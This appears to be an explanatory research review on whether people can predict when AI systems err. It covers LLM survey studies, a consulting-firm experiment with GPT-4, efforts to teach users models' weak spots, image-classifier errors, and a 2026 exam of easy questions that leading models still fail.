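GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. It was still first at 90%, where a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a right answer earns. The reversal appears only at the two highest thresholds, where the scores are very close. At 99%, the best and worst models differ by just 0.013, and Vafa and colleagues give no standard errors. But the order at 99% is nearly the reverse of the order at 50%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

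A more likely explanation is how the score works. When α is 99, one wrong answer counts as much as 99 right ones, so the score is almost entirely the average chance of failure that users gave to the questions a model got wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 means that users gave a little over a 60% chance of success to the questions it missed. For Alpaca, a much weaker model, the figure was only a point or two lower.

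The users were also simulated. BERT predicted whether a person would change their mind about each question, and the researchers filled in the new belief from survey averages. The LLM affected these beliefs only through whether its first answer was right. GPT-4's first answer was right more often, so simulated users trusted it more on every question, including those it went on to miss. This would tend to count against almost any more accurate model. The researchers had also picked many of BERT's training pairs because they seemed likely to change people's minds, so BERT may have overestimated how much people infer about one random question from the answer to another.

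Dividing by the highest possible total also means that the score doesn't reward a model for making fewer mistakes. Suppose one model misses 20 questions in 100, and users think it has a 63% chance of answering each of those correctly. Another misses 60, and users put the chance at 61%. If users hand over each question with a probability equal to that chance, they accept about 13 wrong answers from the first model and 37 from the second. The first model would still have the lower score at the 99% threshold.

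The table shows that people's extra trust in GPT-4 extended to the questions it got wrong, but not that they would have been better off using Alpaca for high-stakes work. All eight LLMs date from 2023. Newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions, but this also gives people more reason to stop looking for mistakes, so the problem may be smaller or larger with them.

The survey has more direct evidence of bad generalization. In three examples, people who saw the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 answer one question correctly became more confident that it would answer another correctly, but it got the second one wrong. It worked out a quantity in economics but failed at a short sum with negative numbers, and it tracked the players of one football team as they swapped positions but failed on a nearly identical question. In the third example, it correctly stated what Hume thought morality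 was based on, then failed to identify which of two short stories described something clearly wrong.

People seem to make fewer such mistakes about one another. In a smaller test that used only high-school chemistry and logic puzzles, Vafa and colleagues told participants that the answers came from either people or AI systems, without saying which. Participants' predictions were correct more often for humans than for AI systems, both when they were confident that an answer would be right and when they expected it to be wrong. The human answers came from only 15 people, so this is weak evidence by itself. But *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a similar gap in a laboratory experiment, where participants predicted other people's choices substantially better than an AI's.

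### Consultants with a convincing but wrong assistant

People have nothing at stake when they answer survey questions about an unnamed model. The consultants studied in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) had a career incentive to do well, because their firm, Boston Consulting Group, passed on recognition for good performance to the committee overseeing their careers. In May and June 2023, 758 consultants each did realistic consulting tasks under one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts.

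About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks for developing a new shoe, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Graders rated their work 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for those without it.

The other half had to use a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with company insiders to advise the head of a clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in to raise revenue. This task had a right answer, and the consultants with GPT-4 found it less often than those without it.

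| Group | Right recommendation | Average time | Coherence rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting introduction | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Together, the two groups with GPT-4 were right 65% of the time, 19 percentage points less than the group without it. (The "19% less likely" in the abstract is this difference in percentage points.) They also finished sooner and wrote more coherent recommendations, so a manager reading the recommendations would have had little indication that more of them were wrong.

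The consultants who had the introduction to prompting did worst. The 11-point gap between them and the others with GPT-4 is about 1.8 standard errors, so it may be chance. But getting a good-looking answer from a model is a different skill from knowing when the answer is wrong, and there is no sign that learning to write better prompts protected anyone.

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, explained on the blog One Useful Thing that they had picked the brand task because GPT-4 would give a "wrong, but convincing" answer to it, and that such a task was hard to find. The 19-point drop therefore shows how much worse consultants can do with GPT-4 on a task of this kind, but not how often they come across one or how AI usually affects work on hard problems. The experiment also can't show which work they would have chosen to give GPT-4, because the researchers assigned both the tasks and the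 tool. Most of the consultants with GPT-4 still got the brand task right, so many of them must have checked or overruled its answer.

The study first appeared as a working paper in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published it in March 2026, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute in *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). The published results still come from GPT-4 as it was in June 2023. Repeating the experiment with a current model would require a new task, since the old one was chosen to fit GPT-4's weaknesses, and a suitable one would be harder to find than it was in 2023.

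### Can people learn where a model fails?

If people generalize badly by default, the obvious remedy is to tell them where the model goes wrong. Anthis and colleagues would call this giving users clarity about a tool whose errors don't match their expectations. Work on this predates LLMs. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) recounts a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues of how a person's mental model of an AI (their picture of what it can and can't do) affects accuracy on a shared task. In their experiment, people formed that picture by working with the AI.

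People can use an AI system and still not learn what kinds of errors it makes. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people used an AI assistant to judge whether videos showed stalled or flowing blood vessels. Afterwards, 72% disagreed or were unsure when asked if they knew what types of errors it made. Two versions of the assistant were tuned to be better at one kind of vessel than the other. Of the 33 people who used those versions and answered a question about which kind led to more errors, only 9 chose the right one. Most thought the assistant made equal numbers of errors on both kinds.

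In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar and colleagues (2021) used carefully chosen examples to teach people beforehand when to rely on an AI. Their method assumes a simple human generalization function, in which a person starts with some rule for when to rely on the AI and each example changes that rule only for similar cases. An algorithm then picked the examples expected to correct the person's rule most. About half of the people trained this way correctly identified where the AI failed, and their performance improved.

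People may learn how a system fails more quickly from a written description than from examples. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told some participants in advance how a model tended to fail at tasks such as classifying birds and satellite images. On these two tasks, participants who got descriptions did better from the start, while the others needed time to notice the failures. On a third task, with reviews, participants without descriptions eventually caught up. Descriptions may therefore help most with systems that people rarely use or that change often.

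Mozannar and colleagues then tried to automate the whole process in 2023. Their program grouped the inputs on which an AI did badly and had an LLM describe each group for people to learn. Learning these descriptions made people more accurate at classifying images with an AI's help, but made no difference when they answered MMLU questions with the help of GPT-3.5.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested whether GPT-3.5's errors had a pattern worth teaching. They used two measures for any group of questions. *Coverage* is the share of the model's errors that fall in the group, and the *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. If a model makes 100 errors, and a group contains 20 of them and 30 right answers, the group's coverage is 20% and its error ratio is 0.67.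 A group with high coverage but a low error ratio is a poor one to teach people to avoid, because they would give up many right answers.

Stringham and colleagues counted a group of questions as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one question in three wrong. Two health subjects in MMLU met this threshold and contained 36.7% of GPT-3.5's errors on health questions. Every mathematics subject met it, so the lesson would have been not to use GPT-3.5 for mathematics.

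The program's descriptions were a more likely cause. Stringham and colleagues had another LLM rate how well the descriptions matched the known weak spots, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those from Mozannar and colleagues' method never averaged above 3.25 for any model and set of questions, and a description rated 3 often leaves out something important. Simply giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases, with averages often close to 4.

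Mozannar and colleagues may also have missed a benefit of the teaching because they measured how many questions people got right with the AI's help. Someone who correctly distrusts a model on an anatomy question still has to know some anatomy to answer it. Stringham and colleagues therefore repeated the teaching with the same descriptions and asked 20 people only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating its failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

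That result is encouraging, but it needs a bigger and stricter test. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They saw the same 20 questions before and after the lesson, and no comparison group saw the questions twice without the lesson. Accuracy also rose from 0 to 63% on questions that none of the descriptions covered, so something besides the descriptions may have helped.

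The lesson also made some predictions much worse. Accuracy at predicting GPT-3.5's failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about general facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think people applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. Even people who have been told where a model fails have to generalize from the description to each question, and they can get that wrong.

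As models improve, there may be fewer error patterns to teach people. On a set of school mathematics problems sorted by skill, five skills passed the test for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one skill passed for GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11.2% of errors. The comparison excludes one skill on which accuracy was 0%. Someone who perfectly followed a warning about GPT-4o's one skill would still encounter most of its mistakes, which are scattered among problems it usually gets right.

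What people learn about one model may also be out of date by the next. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a study of people using an AI assistant for data science, therefore argues that courses should teach people to revise their picture of a system rather than teach them what a particular system knows. Some participants needed more than five failures in a row to realize that their picture was wrong. Cabrera and colleagues suggest a more modest solution: giving users a new description of the model's failures with every update. Someone would have to find those failures each time the model changes.

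## When people correctly guess which photographs will fool a classifier

People predict machine errors much better when the machine is an image classifier and they can see the picture. An image classifier assigns a photograph one label, such as "dragonfly" or "broom", from a fixed list. The classifiers in these experiments were mostly trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and are now out of date. But the experiments are still the strongest evidence that people with no training can anticipate where a machine will go wrong.

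### Ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong

A *natural adversarial example* is an unaltered photograph that classifiers consistently get wrong. Much of the research on fooling classifiers instead uses deliberately altered images. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 natural adversarial examples. They downloaded pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and discarded every one that a standard classifier, ResNet-50, got right. They then limited how often the same mistake could appear and chose clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, discarding the correctly classified pictures reduced 81,413 to 8,925, limiting repeated mistakes reduced those to 1,452, and selection by hand left 80.

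A different classifier, DenseNet-121, got only about 2% of the collection right, although ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal pictures of the same things. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% right. Someone who assumed that a classifier would recognize whatever people can would therefore be wrong about these pictures almost every time.

However, the cause of the error is often visible. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers associate snow with shovels, wood with nails, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, because these things often appear together in photographs. Classifiers also rely heavily on colour and texture. Other errors make less sense to people. In a series of pictures of a swimming alligator, the labels changed erratically from one picture to the next and included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

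### Predicting which pictures fail

In *When will AI misclassify?*, Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) tested whether people with no special knowledge could predict which photographs machines would misclassify. In the first of five experiments, people chose between two options and predicted the errors accurately.

People might have guessed which photographs would fool the classifier just by noticing that a picture was an unusual example of its kind. The next three experiments tested whether they could also predict the wrong label. A classifier might label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial, for example, or a beach umbrella made of straw as a broom. People could predict such labels too, which requires noticing what the object resembles. In the fifth experiment, they could still anticipate the errors when the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, which is closer to the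 job of someone supervising a machine.

In a similar test, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021, *Trivial or impossible*) showed nine people 149 pairs of ImageNet photographs. In each pair, all the networks in the study had classified one photograph correctly and the other incorrectly. People picked the correctly classified photograph 81.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and even the least accurate person scored 72%. The average is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.81. By contrast, people's predictions about ChatGPT's answers to mathematics problems explained almost none of the variation in its results.

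Meding and colleagues' figure probably overstates how well people would do with ordinary photographs. Only two of the nine observers were completely new to research on these networks, and the pairs left out every photograph on which the networks disagreed. In a comparison of 11 very different networks, Meding and colleagues found that 46% of photographs were "trivial" (at least 10 networks got them right) and 11.5% were "impossible" (at least 10 got them wrong). Results for the other 42.5% are presumably harder to predict.

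With an AUC of 0.81, a supervisor would also still have a lot to check. Suppose that a classifier gets 20 photographs in 100 wrong, and that people's impressions of difficulty follow the usual bell curves. To catch 16 of the 20 errors, the supervisor would also have to flag about 27 of the 80 photographs that the classifier got right. The supervisor would then check about 43 photographs instead of 100, but the classifier would have been right about most of them.

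Meding and colleagues had eight people describe 300 photographs to find out what makes a photograph hard to classify. On average, networks were right 64% of the time when a photograph had a clear main category of object and 37% when it had none. They were right 61% of the time when the objects looked normal and 34% when the objects were presented very oddly, for example from an unusual viewpoint. A person can see all of these features at a glance. Some of the errors may be partly due to the dataset, though. If a photograph shows several objects and its ImageNet label names only one, a classifier that names another is counted as wrong.

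### Guessing the label for a meaningless pattern

The work on photographs followed a more controversial study of artificial images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) used pictures that other researchers had made to fool classifiers. Some were abstract patterns, such as a round golden blob that a classifier labelled "bagel". Others were photographs, handwritten digits or 3D objects with small alterations. Zhou and Firestone told people that a machine had given surprising answers to these images and asked them to guess the answers.

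In the first of eight experiments, 200 people chose between the machine's label and one taken at random from another image. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time. For most of the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone instead reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance. That share ranged from 81% to 98% across all eight experiments.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure makes weak agreement look strong. When people chose from 48 labels for each of 48 images, anyone who agreed with the machine on just two images counted as above chance. By this method, even a group of blindfolded people would show about 45% agreement. They instead calculated the average agreement in each experiment.

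| What people had to do | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the machine's label for a pattern over a random label | 74% | 50% |
| Choose its first-choice label for a pattern over its second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Choose its label for a pattern from 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of eight images resembling television static | 29% | 12.5% |
| Say which digit it saw in an altered handwritten digit | 16% | 11% |
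| Choose its label for a photograph with a small altered patch | 73% | 50% |
| Choose its label for a 3D object with an altered surface | 60% | 50% |

Agreement was always above chance, but often only slightly, and it depended on which wrong answers people had to choose from. The classifier labelled one pattern with a fluorescent orange curve "volcano". Someone choosing between a volcano and three random objects can eliminate anything that isn't orange or curved. Dujmović and colleagues gave 100 people alternatives that also fitted the pattern, in this case a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Across ten images, these people chose the classifier's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Another 100 people, who had random alternatives, chose it 49.8% of the time.

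Zhou and Firestone had tried to rule out this kind of guessing by using the classifier's second choice as the alternative answer. But the classifier was more than 99% confident in its first choice, so its second choice would not necessarily tempt people. Dujmović and colleagues also made static-like images, and people did no better than chance on them.

People may still be slightly sensitive to changes that look meaningless. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in a panda photograph that researchers had altered very slightly to make a classifier answer "gibbon". Google DeepMind (2024) later showed people pairs of altered versions of the same photograph, some of which differed from the original by at most two levels per pixel. When asked, for example, which version looked more like a cat, people chose the one altered to make a network answer "cat" more than half the time.

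The criticism about answer options also applies to natural photographs. Someone who picks "sundial" over another label might never have thought of a sundial unprompted, so Nartker and colleagues' results on wrong labels may depend partly on the alternatives. Their result on which photographs fail avoids this problem because people judged the photographs without choosing a label. Predicting which photographs will fail is also the more useful skill for a supervisor, who can check a suspicious picture without knowing what the classifier will call it.

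In one experiment, Zhou and Firestone showed people the patterns with all 48 labels and asked "What is this?", without mentioning a machine. Agreement with the classifier was 10%, the same as when people tried to guess its answer. So people probably made their guesses from what the patterns looked like to them, without needing a theory of how the classifier worked. This helped to the extent that the classifier relied on features they noticed too. It is a kind of projection based on what people see in an image rather than how hard they find it to identify.

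### Predicting whether a spacecraft will land

People did much worse at predicting landings in a video game. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) used Lunar Lander, in which a player fires engines to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The AI was a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. After playing 30 rounds themselves, 119 students in Zurich watched recordings of 20 landings by the AI and 20 by a human. Each recording stopped after 50–75% of the flight, and the students predicted whether the landing would succeed. They earned money for correct predictions but weren't told during the task which ones were correct.

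The researchers chose recordings in which the AI and the human each succeeded 60% of the time. Among students who knew whether the AI or the human was flying, the shares of correct predictions were as follows.

| Pilot | Successful landings | Failed landings |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 62% | 54% |
| Human | 70% | 66% |

Overall, these students were right about 59% of the AI's landings and 68% of the human's. They would have done slightly better on the AI's landings by predicting success every time, though they had some ability to tell its good landings from its bad ones.

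These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 81% that Meding and colleagues measured, because choosing between two photographs is easier than judging one landing at a time. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the students would have picked the successful landing from a pair about 61% of the time for the AI and 74% for the human. The extreme photographs that Meding and colleagues used must explain part of the remaining difference from 81%, but they can't explain why the AI was harder to predict than a human in the same game.

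The gap was similar when other students made their predictions without knowing who was flying, so the label "AI" doesn't explain it either. Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to how the AI flew. People usually try to steady the craft over the middle of the screen and then bring it down between the flags. The AI tended to steer outside the flags and then slide the craft along the ground into position. Someone expecting a human approach may have mistaken a landing that was going well for a miss.

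The students also didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. On average, they thought they had made about the same number of correct predictions for each pilot. Students who landed more often themselves were more confident in their predictions, but no more accurate. This is a problem for anyone who assigns an experienced operator to watch over an AI system, because experience at the task may make the operator more confident about what the system will do without making them better at predicting it.

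### Why photographs may be easier to judge

The experiments differ in so many ways that any explanation of the contrast is an interpretation. A plausible one is that people can see what misleads an image classifier. They can see the bird's shadow and the straw of the umbrella in the photograph and recognize that these look like parts of something else. In the lander game, success or failure depends partly on how the AI has learned to fly, which people see only as the landing unfolds. Whether a language model answers correctly may depend on its training text, which the user never sees. People could not have known from the wording of an easy arithmetic problem that ChatGPT 3.5 would get it wrong.

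Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) provide some support for this in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*. Their earlier work had found that people tend to assume an AI makes decisions the way they do. In this study, they asked people to predict a classifier's labels for normal and natural adversarial photographs. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier, and sets of examples both made its errors easier to catch. If people sometimes miss the misleading feature, it makes sense that pointing to it would help.

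Even when people can see the whole input, they can predict a classifier's response only if the feature it relies on means something to them. Every pixel of Dujmović and colleagues' static images was visible, but people couldn't predict how the classifier would label them. Some of the contrast may also come from the design of the lander experiment, which gave students no feedback from which to learn how the AI tends to behave. If people predicted the AI as well as they predicted the human after watching some complete AI landings, that would suggest the problem was mostly unfamiliarity.

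### Models that answer questions about pictures

These experiments all used classifiers that choose from a fixed set of labels. Current vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, can answer almost any question about a picture, so their errors may be easier or harder to predict.

People might be able to learn to predict these errors, even if they wouldn't guess them unaided, because the errors seem to be regular. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed answers to visual reasoning questions by cause. On questions that five or more models got wrong, a median of 80% of the models failed for the same reason.

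But the cause of an error often isn't visible in the photograph. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that vision-language models tend to neglect the image and rely on what the text makes likely. In one study it reviews, ten models followed the text when the text and the image disagreed. In another, models' answers stayed the same when researchers blurred the image completely. Someone looking for a cue like the bird's shadow would find none in such a picture, or in a picture of tangled ropes whose loops models will miscount. More accurate models don't necessarily make errors that are more like people's, either. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* reports consistent differences from human perception even in models that outperform people overall.

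Repeating Nartker and colleagues' first experiment with a current model would be fairly simple. Researchers could show people two pictures, each with a question, and ask which of the two questions the model got wrong. If the interpretation above is right, people should do well when something in the picture misled the model, and perform close to chance when the model was relying on the text.

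## Easy questions that strong models still get wrong

People who assume that a model finds the same questions easy as they do tend not to check its answers to easy questions. That is safe only if the model no longer makes mistakes on them, and even the best models of late 2026 still do. A model shows *difficulty discordance* when it fails at tasks people find easy but succeeds at tasks they find hard. The best-known study of it covers models that are now obsolete, but a test published in late November 2026 shows how much of the problem remains.

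### Thirty-two models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which came from an open scientific collaboration. The oldest dated from 2020, and the newest were two versions of GPT-4 from 2023. Some were raw models, without the usual further training to follow instructions.

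Every model did five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another city, answering multiple-choice science questions, and transforming information, for example by pulling the domain out of an email address. The researchers put each question to the models in 15 different wordings. To measure difficulty, they asked people what share of people would fail, then looked for a feature of each task that matched those expectations, such as the number of letters in an anagram. On the resulting scale from 0 to 100, unscrambling "efe" has a difficulty of 18 and "ngiotuq" 50.

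As human difficulty rose, every model was right less often, and the correlations were strong for everything except BLOOM's additions. This seems to conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that ChatGPT 3.5's errors in school mathematics did not follow human difficulty. The likely reason is that this study's questions covered a wider range of difficulty. The hardest were 100-digit sums and graduate-level chemistry, far beyond anything in a school test, and a model that does equally well on all school problems can still fail on those.

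However, the models made errors at almost every level of difficulty. The one exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Suppose that one model answers every question correctly on the five easiest of ten levels and none on the other five. A second model is right 75% of the time on the easiest level, and its accuracy falls steadily to 30% on the hardest. Difficulty predicts the errors of both, but a user can safely stop checking answers only with the first model, on the five easiest levels. Zhou and colleagues measured how closely each model matched the first pattern, and the models trained to follow instructions were further from it than the raw ones. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the easiest level.

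Even the easiest geography questions may be too hard for most people, since the three that the researchers print as examples all have a difficulty above 90. Failures on the anagrams and basic science questions are therefore better evidence of discordance.

### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

Zhou and colleagues also distinguished wrong answers from *avoidant* ones, in which the model declines, says that it doesn't know, or produces text that doesn't address the question. Avoidant answers were common in the raw models but had almost disappeared in GPT-4, replaced partly by correct answers and partly by wrong ones.

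In a hypothetical example, a model gets 40 out of 100 questions right, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong. After further training, it gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. It is now more accurate, but someone who acts on every answer will make 35 mistakes instead of 20. Of the questions the model doesn't get right, the share it answers wrongly rather than avoids has risen from 33% to 88%. In the study, this share rose with model size and with instruction training.

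The title's claim that models became less reliable depends on counting avoidance as good. That is generous to the raw models, because much of their avoidance was rambling that nobody could read as an answer. The rambling protected users, since they wouldn't act on it, but it wasn't caution. A cautious model would avoid hard questions more often than easy ones, and few models of either type did. Instruction training produced more genuine admissions of ignorance, but not consistently, and not enough to offset the overall drop in avoidance.

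In a second study, participants saw models' outputs and judged whether they were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said that they were unsure. They often judged wrong answers to be correct, even on questions they recognized as hard. According to Futurism, they misjudged between 10% and 40% of answers. The models and the participants both made few errors only on easy sums and many of the anagrams, where answers are simple to check. Most participants were not experts, so professionals checking work in their own field might do better.

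The study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, as leading models now do, so its results don't show whether leading models still get easy questions wrong. Some of the same researchers have since built a method that uses the demands of a task to predict whether a model will succeed at it.

### An exam made of easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, gave 544 short questions to 18 models released since July 2026. More than half of the questions are about pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

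The team started from failures that people shared on social media and sorted them into 23 basic skills, such as counting objects or reordering a string of letters. They then wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a failure on it had to look absurd. This left 321 questions. The researchers tried to write four variants of each, changing names, layout or details but not the logic, and kept a variant only if it also made some model fail. They managed this for 315 questions.

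Four people then answered each original question using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The researchers dropped every question that fewer than three of the four got right, and then 115 more that turned out to be ambiguous or otherwise faulty. Each of the remaining 136 questions has three variants, making 136 families of four. People answered these originals correctly 90.8% of the time, typically in about a minute.

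### What sixteen tries in a row measure

Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The simplest score is the share of all these tries that were right. The researchers were more interested in how often a model would succeed every time, so they also calculated the chance that four tries on each of the four questions in a family, 16 in all, would all be right. If a model got *c* of its six tries at a question right, the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all right is

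C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from *c*. That is 1 if all six were right, 1/3 if five were, 1/15 if four were, and 0 otherwise. The score for a family is the product of the figures for its four questions.

A single error lowers the score sharply on this measure. A model that makes one error in 24 tries at a family is right 95.8% of the time. But the wrong try has a four-in-six chance of being among the four picked for its question, so the family scores only 33%.

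| Errors in 24 tries | Single tries right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One | 95.8% | 33.3% |
| Two, on different questions | 91.7% | 11.1% |
| Two, on the same question | 91.7% | 6.7% |
| Six, all on the same question | 75% | 0% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but their average on the stricter measure was 85.8%. The table below gives the results for those five and three others. Its middle columns show a model's chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries, and its chance of answering correctly all four times.

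| Model | Single tries | At least once in four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
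| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, it is rarely because they lack the ability, since nearly every model solved nearly every family at least once. But that is a very lenient test, because a model passes a family with one right answer in 16 tries at four different questions.

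The middle columns show that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is almost as likely to be right every time as to be right at least once, so when it misses a question it nearly always misses it on every try. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time, not 92.4%. There seem to be about a dozen questions out of 544 that it can't do. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, by contrast, often got the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. Averaged over the 18 models, consistent and inconsistent failures each account for about half of the shortfall.

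Asking a model the same question again can expose an error it makes only some of the time, but is much less useful for catching an error it makes every time.

Success on one question was also a poor guide to success on the next. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any failures had them on only one of the four questions, and a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the others. These results undermine the sort of inference people made when they saw Llama-2 follow the players of one football team and then expected it to answer a nearly identical question correctly.

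Models from different companies tended to fail the same question. In one family of four questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 wrong tries on the other three variants combined. The researchers had checked by hand that this variant was unambiguous and followed the same logic as the rest. The difficulty presumably comes from the picture or the wording, but a person comparing the four questions might not spot it.

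### Misread pictures and the limits of extra reasoning

The researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 label the cause of each wrong answer, and it attributed 73% of them to misreading a picture. The largest groups were errors about a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounts (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the models tested, but Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the labelling and got a similar figure, 72%.

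Some of this is because 58% of the questions came with a picture. But questions with pictures were also harder for the models. On the 16-try measure, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on families without pictures and between 64% and 89% on families with them.

Many of the errors would be easy to overlook because they look plausible. In 40% of wrong answers, the model was off by one or got a single element wrong, such as counting three mugs instead of four. In another 8%, the model solved a familiar puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise.

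Models still rarely avoid answering. They declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the cases they failed, although they had little reason to decline on questions this easy. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Nobody counted how often the models hedged when they were right, so it isn't clear whether users should treat hedging as a warning.

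Most current models can spend more or less time reasoning before they answer, and the extra time helped a great deal on questions about text and symbols. Between low and high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the 16-try measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Across all 18 models, more effort added an average of 28.5 points on questions that set strict rules about the answer, but 1.9 points on counting objects. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's vision score fell from 62.1% to 47.9% with more reasoning, though the margins of error are wide because there were only 51 families of vision questions.

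Reasoning may help so little because it works on what the model has already taken from the picture. If a model has merged two overlapping keys into one, recounting from its own description won't recover the missing key. This is only a plausible explanation, but it fits with Claude Fable 5 doing much better on Zhang and colleagues' picture puzzles once it could use its own image-analysis code. Kelly and colleagues allowed no such tools, so a model in ordinary use may do better on some of these questions.

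### People and models find different things hard

On this exam, models tended to do better on the skills that people found harder. Across 19 skills, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%), where the models averaged 98%, and most accurate on vision questions (84%), where the models averaged 83%. Logical deduction was the hardest skill for people, but models almost always got it right.

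That correlation doesn't establish a general law. It compares people's results on all 315 candidate questions with models' results on the 136 families that survived. More importantly, Narayanan's objection to Moravec's paradox applies here, because the researchers kept only questions that looked easy and that some model had failed. This leaves out everything that is easy for both people and models, and everything that is hard for both. People may also have done badly at the mathematical questions for a simpler reason. By mid-2026, it probably took fiddly questions to make a leading model fail at letters and numbers, and people make mistakes on those when they have no calculator. For instance, when asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three out of four people added or left out a letter.

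Models did no better on questions that all four people had solved (89%) than on questions that only three had solved (93%). But this is weak evidence on whether human difficulty matters, because four people are too few to show whether one group of questions is harder than the other. If each person had had an 87% chance of solving any given question, luck alone would have produced the split that the researchers found, with 86 questions solved by all four people and 50 by three.

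Neither result therefore contradicts Zhou and colleagues' finding that errors rise with difficulty within a single kind of task, such as anagrams of three to 20 letters. A user can still expect a model to get longer sums wrong more often than shorter ones. But the exam shows that this pattern doesn't carry over from one kind of task to another, so a user can't conclude that a model able to solve a logic puzzle can also count mugs.

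### Chosen because a model failed them

The exam's scores don't measure how often models fail on easy tasks in general. Suppose a model gets 990 of 1,000 easy questions right, and a test keeps only the 50 that at least one model has failed. Those 50 include the ten this model got wrong, so it scores 80% on the test although it is right 99% of the time overall. Kelly and colleagues list this as a limitation, and add that most of the pictures came from an image generator and may not represent ordinary photographs.

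The filter probably affects some models more than others. GPT-5.5 was one of the models whose mistakes decided which questions to keep, and it got 84.5% of single tries right, compared with 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Much of that difference may be real progress, but part of it could come from how the questions were selected.

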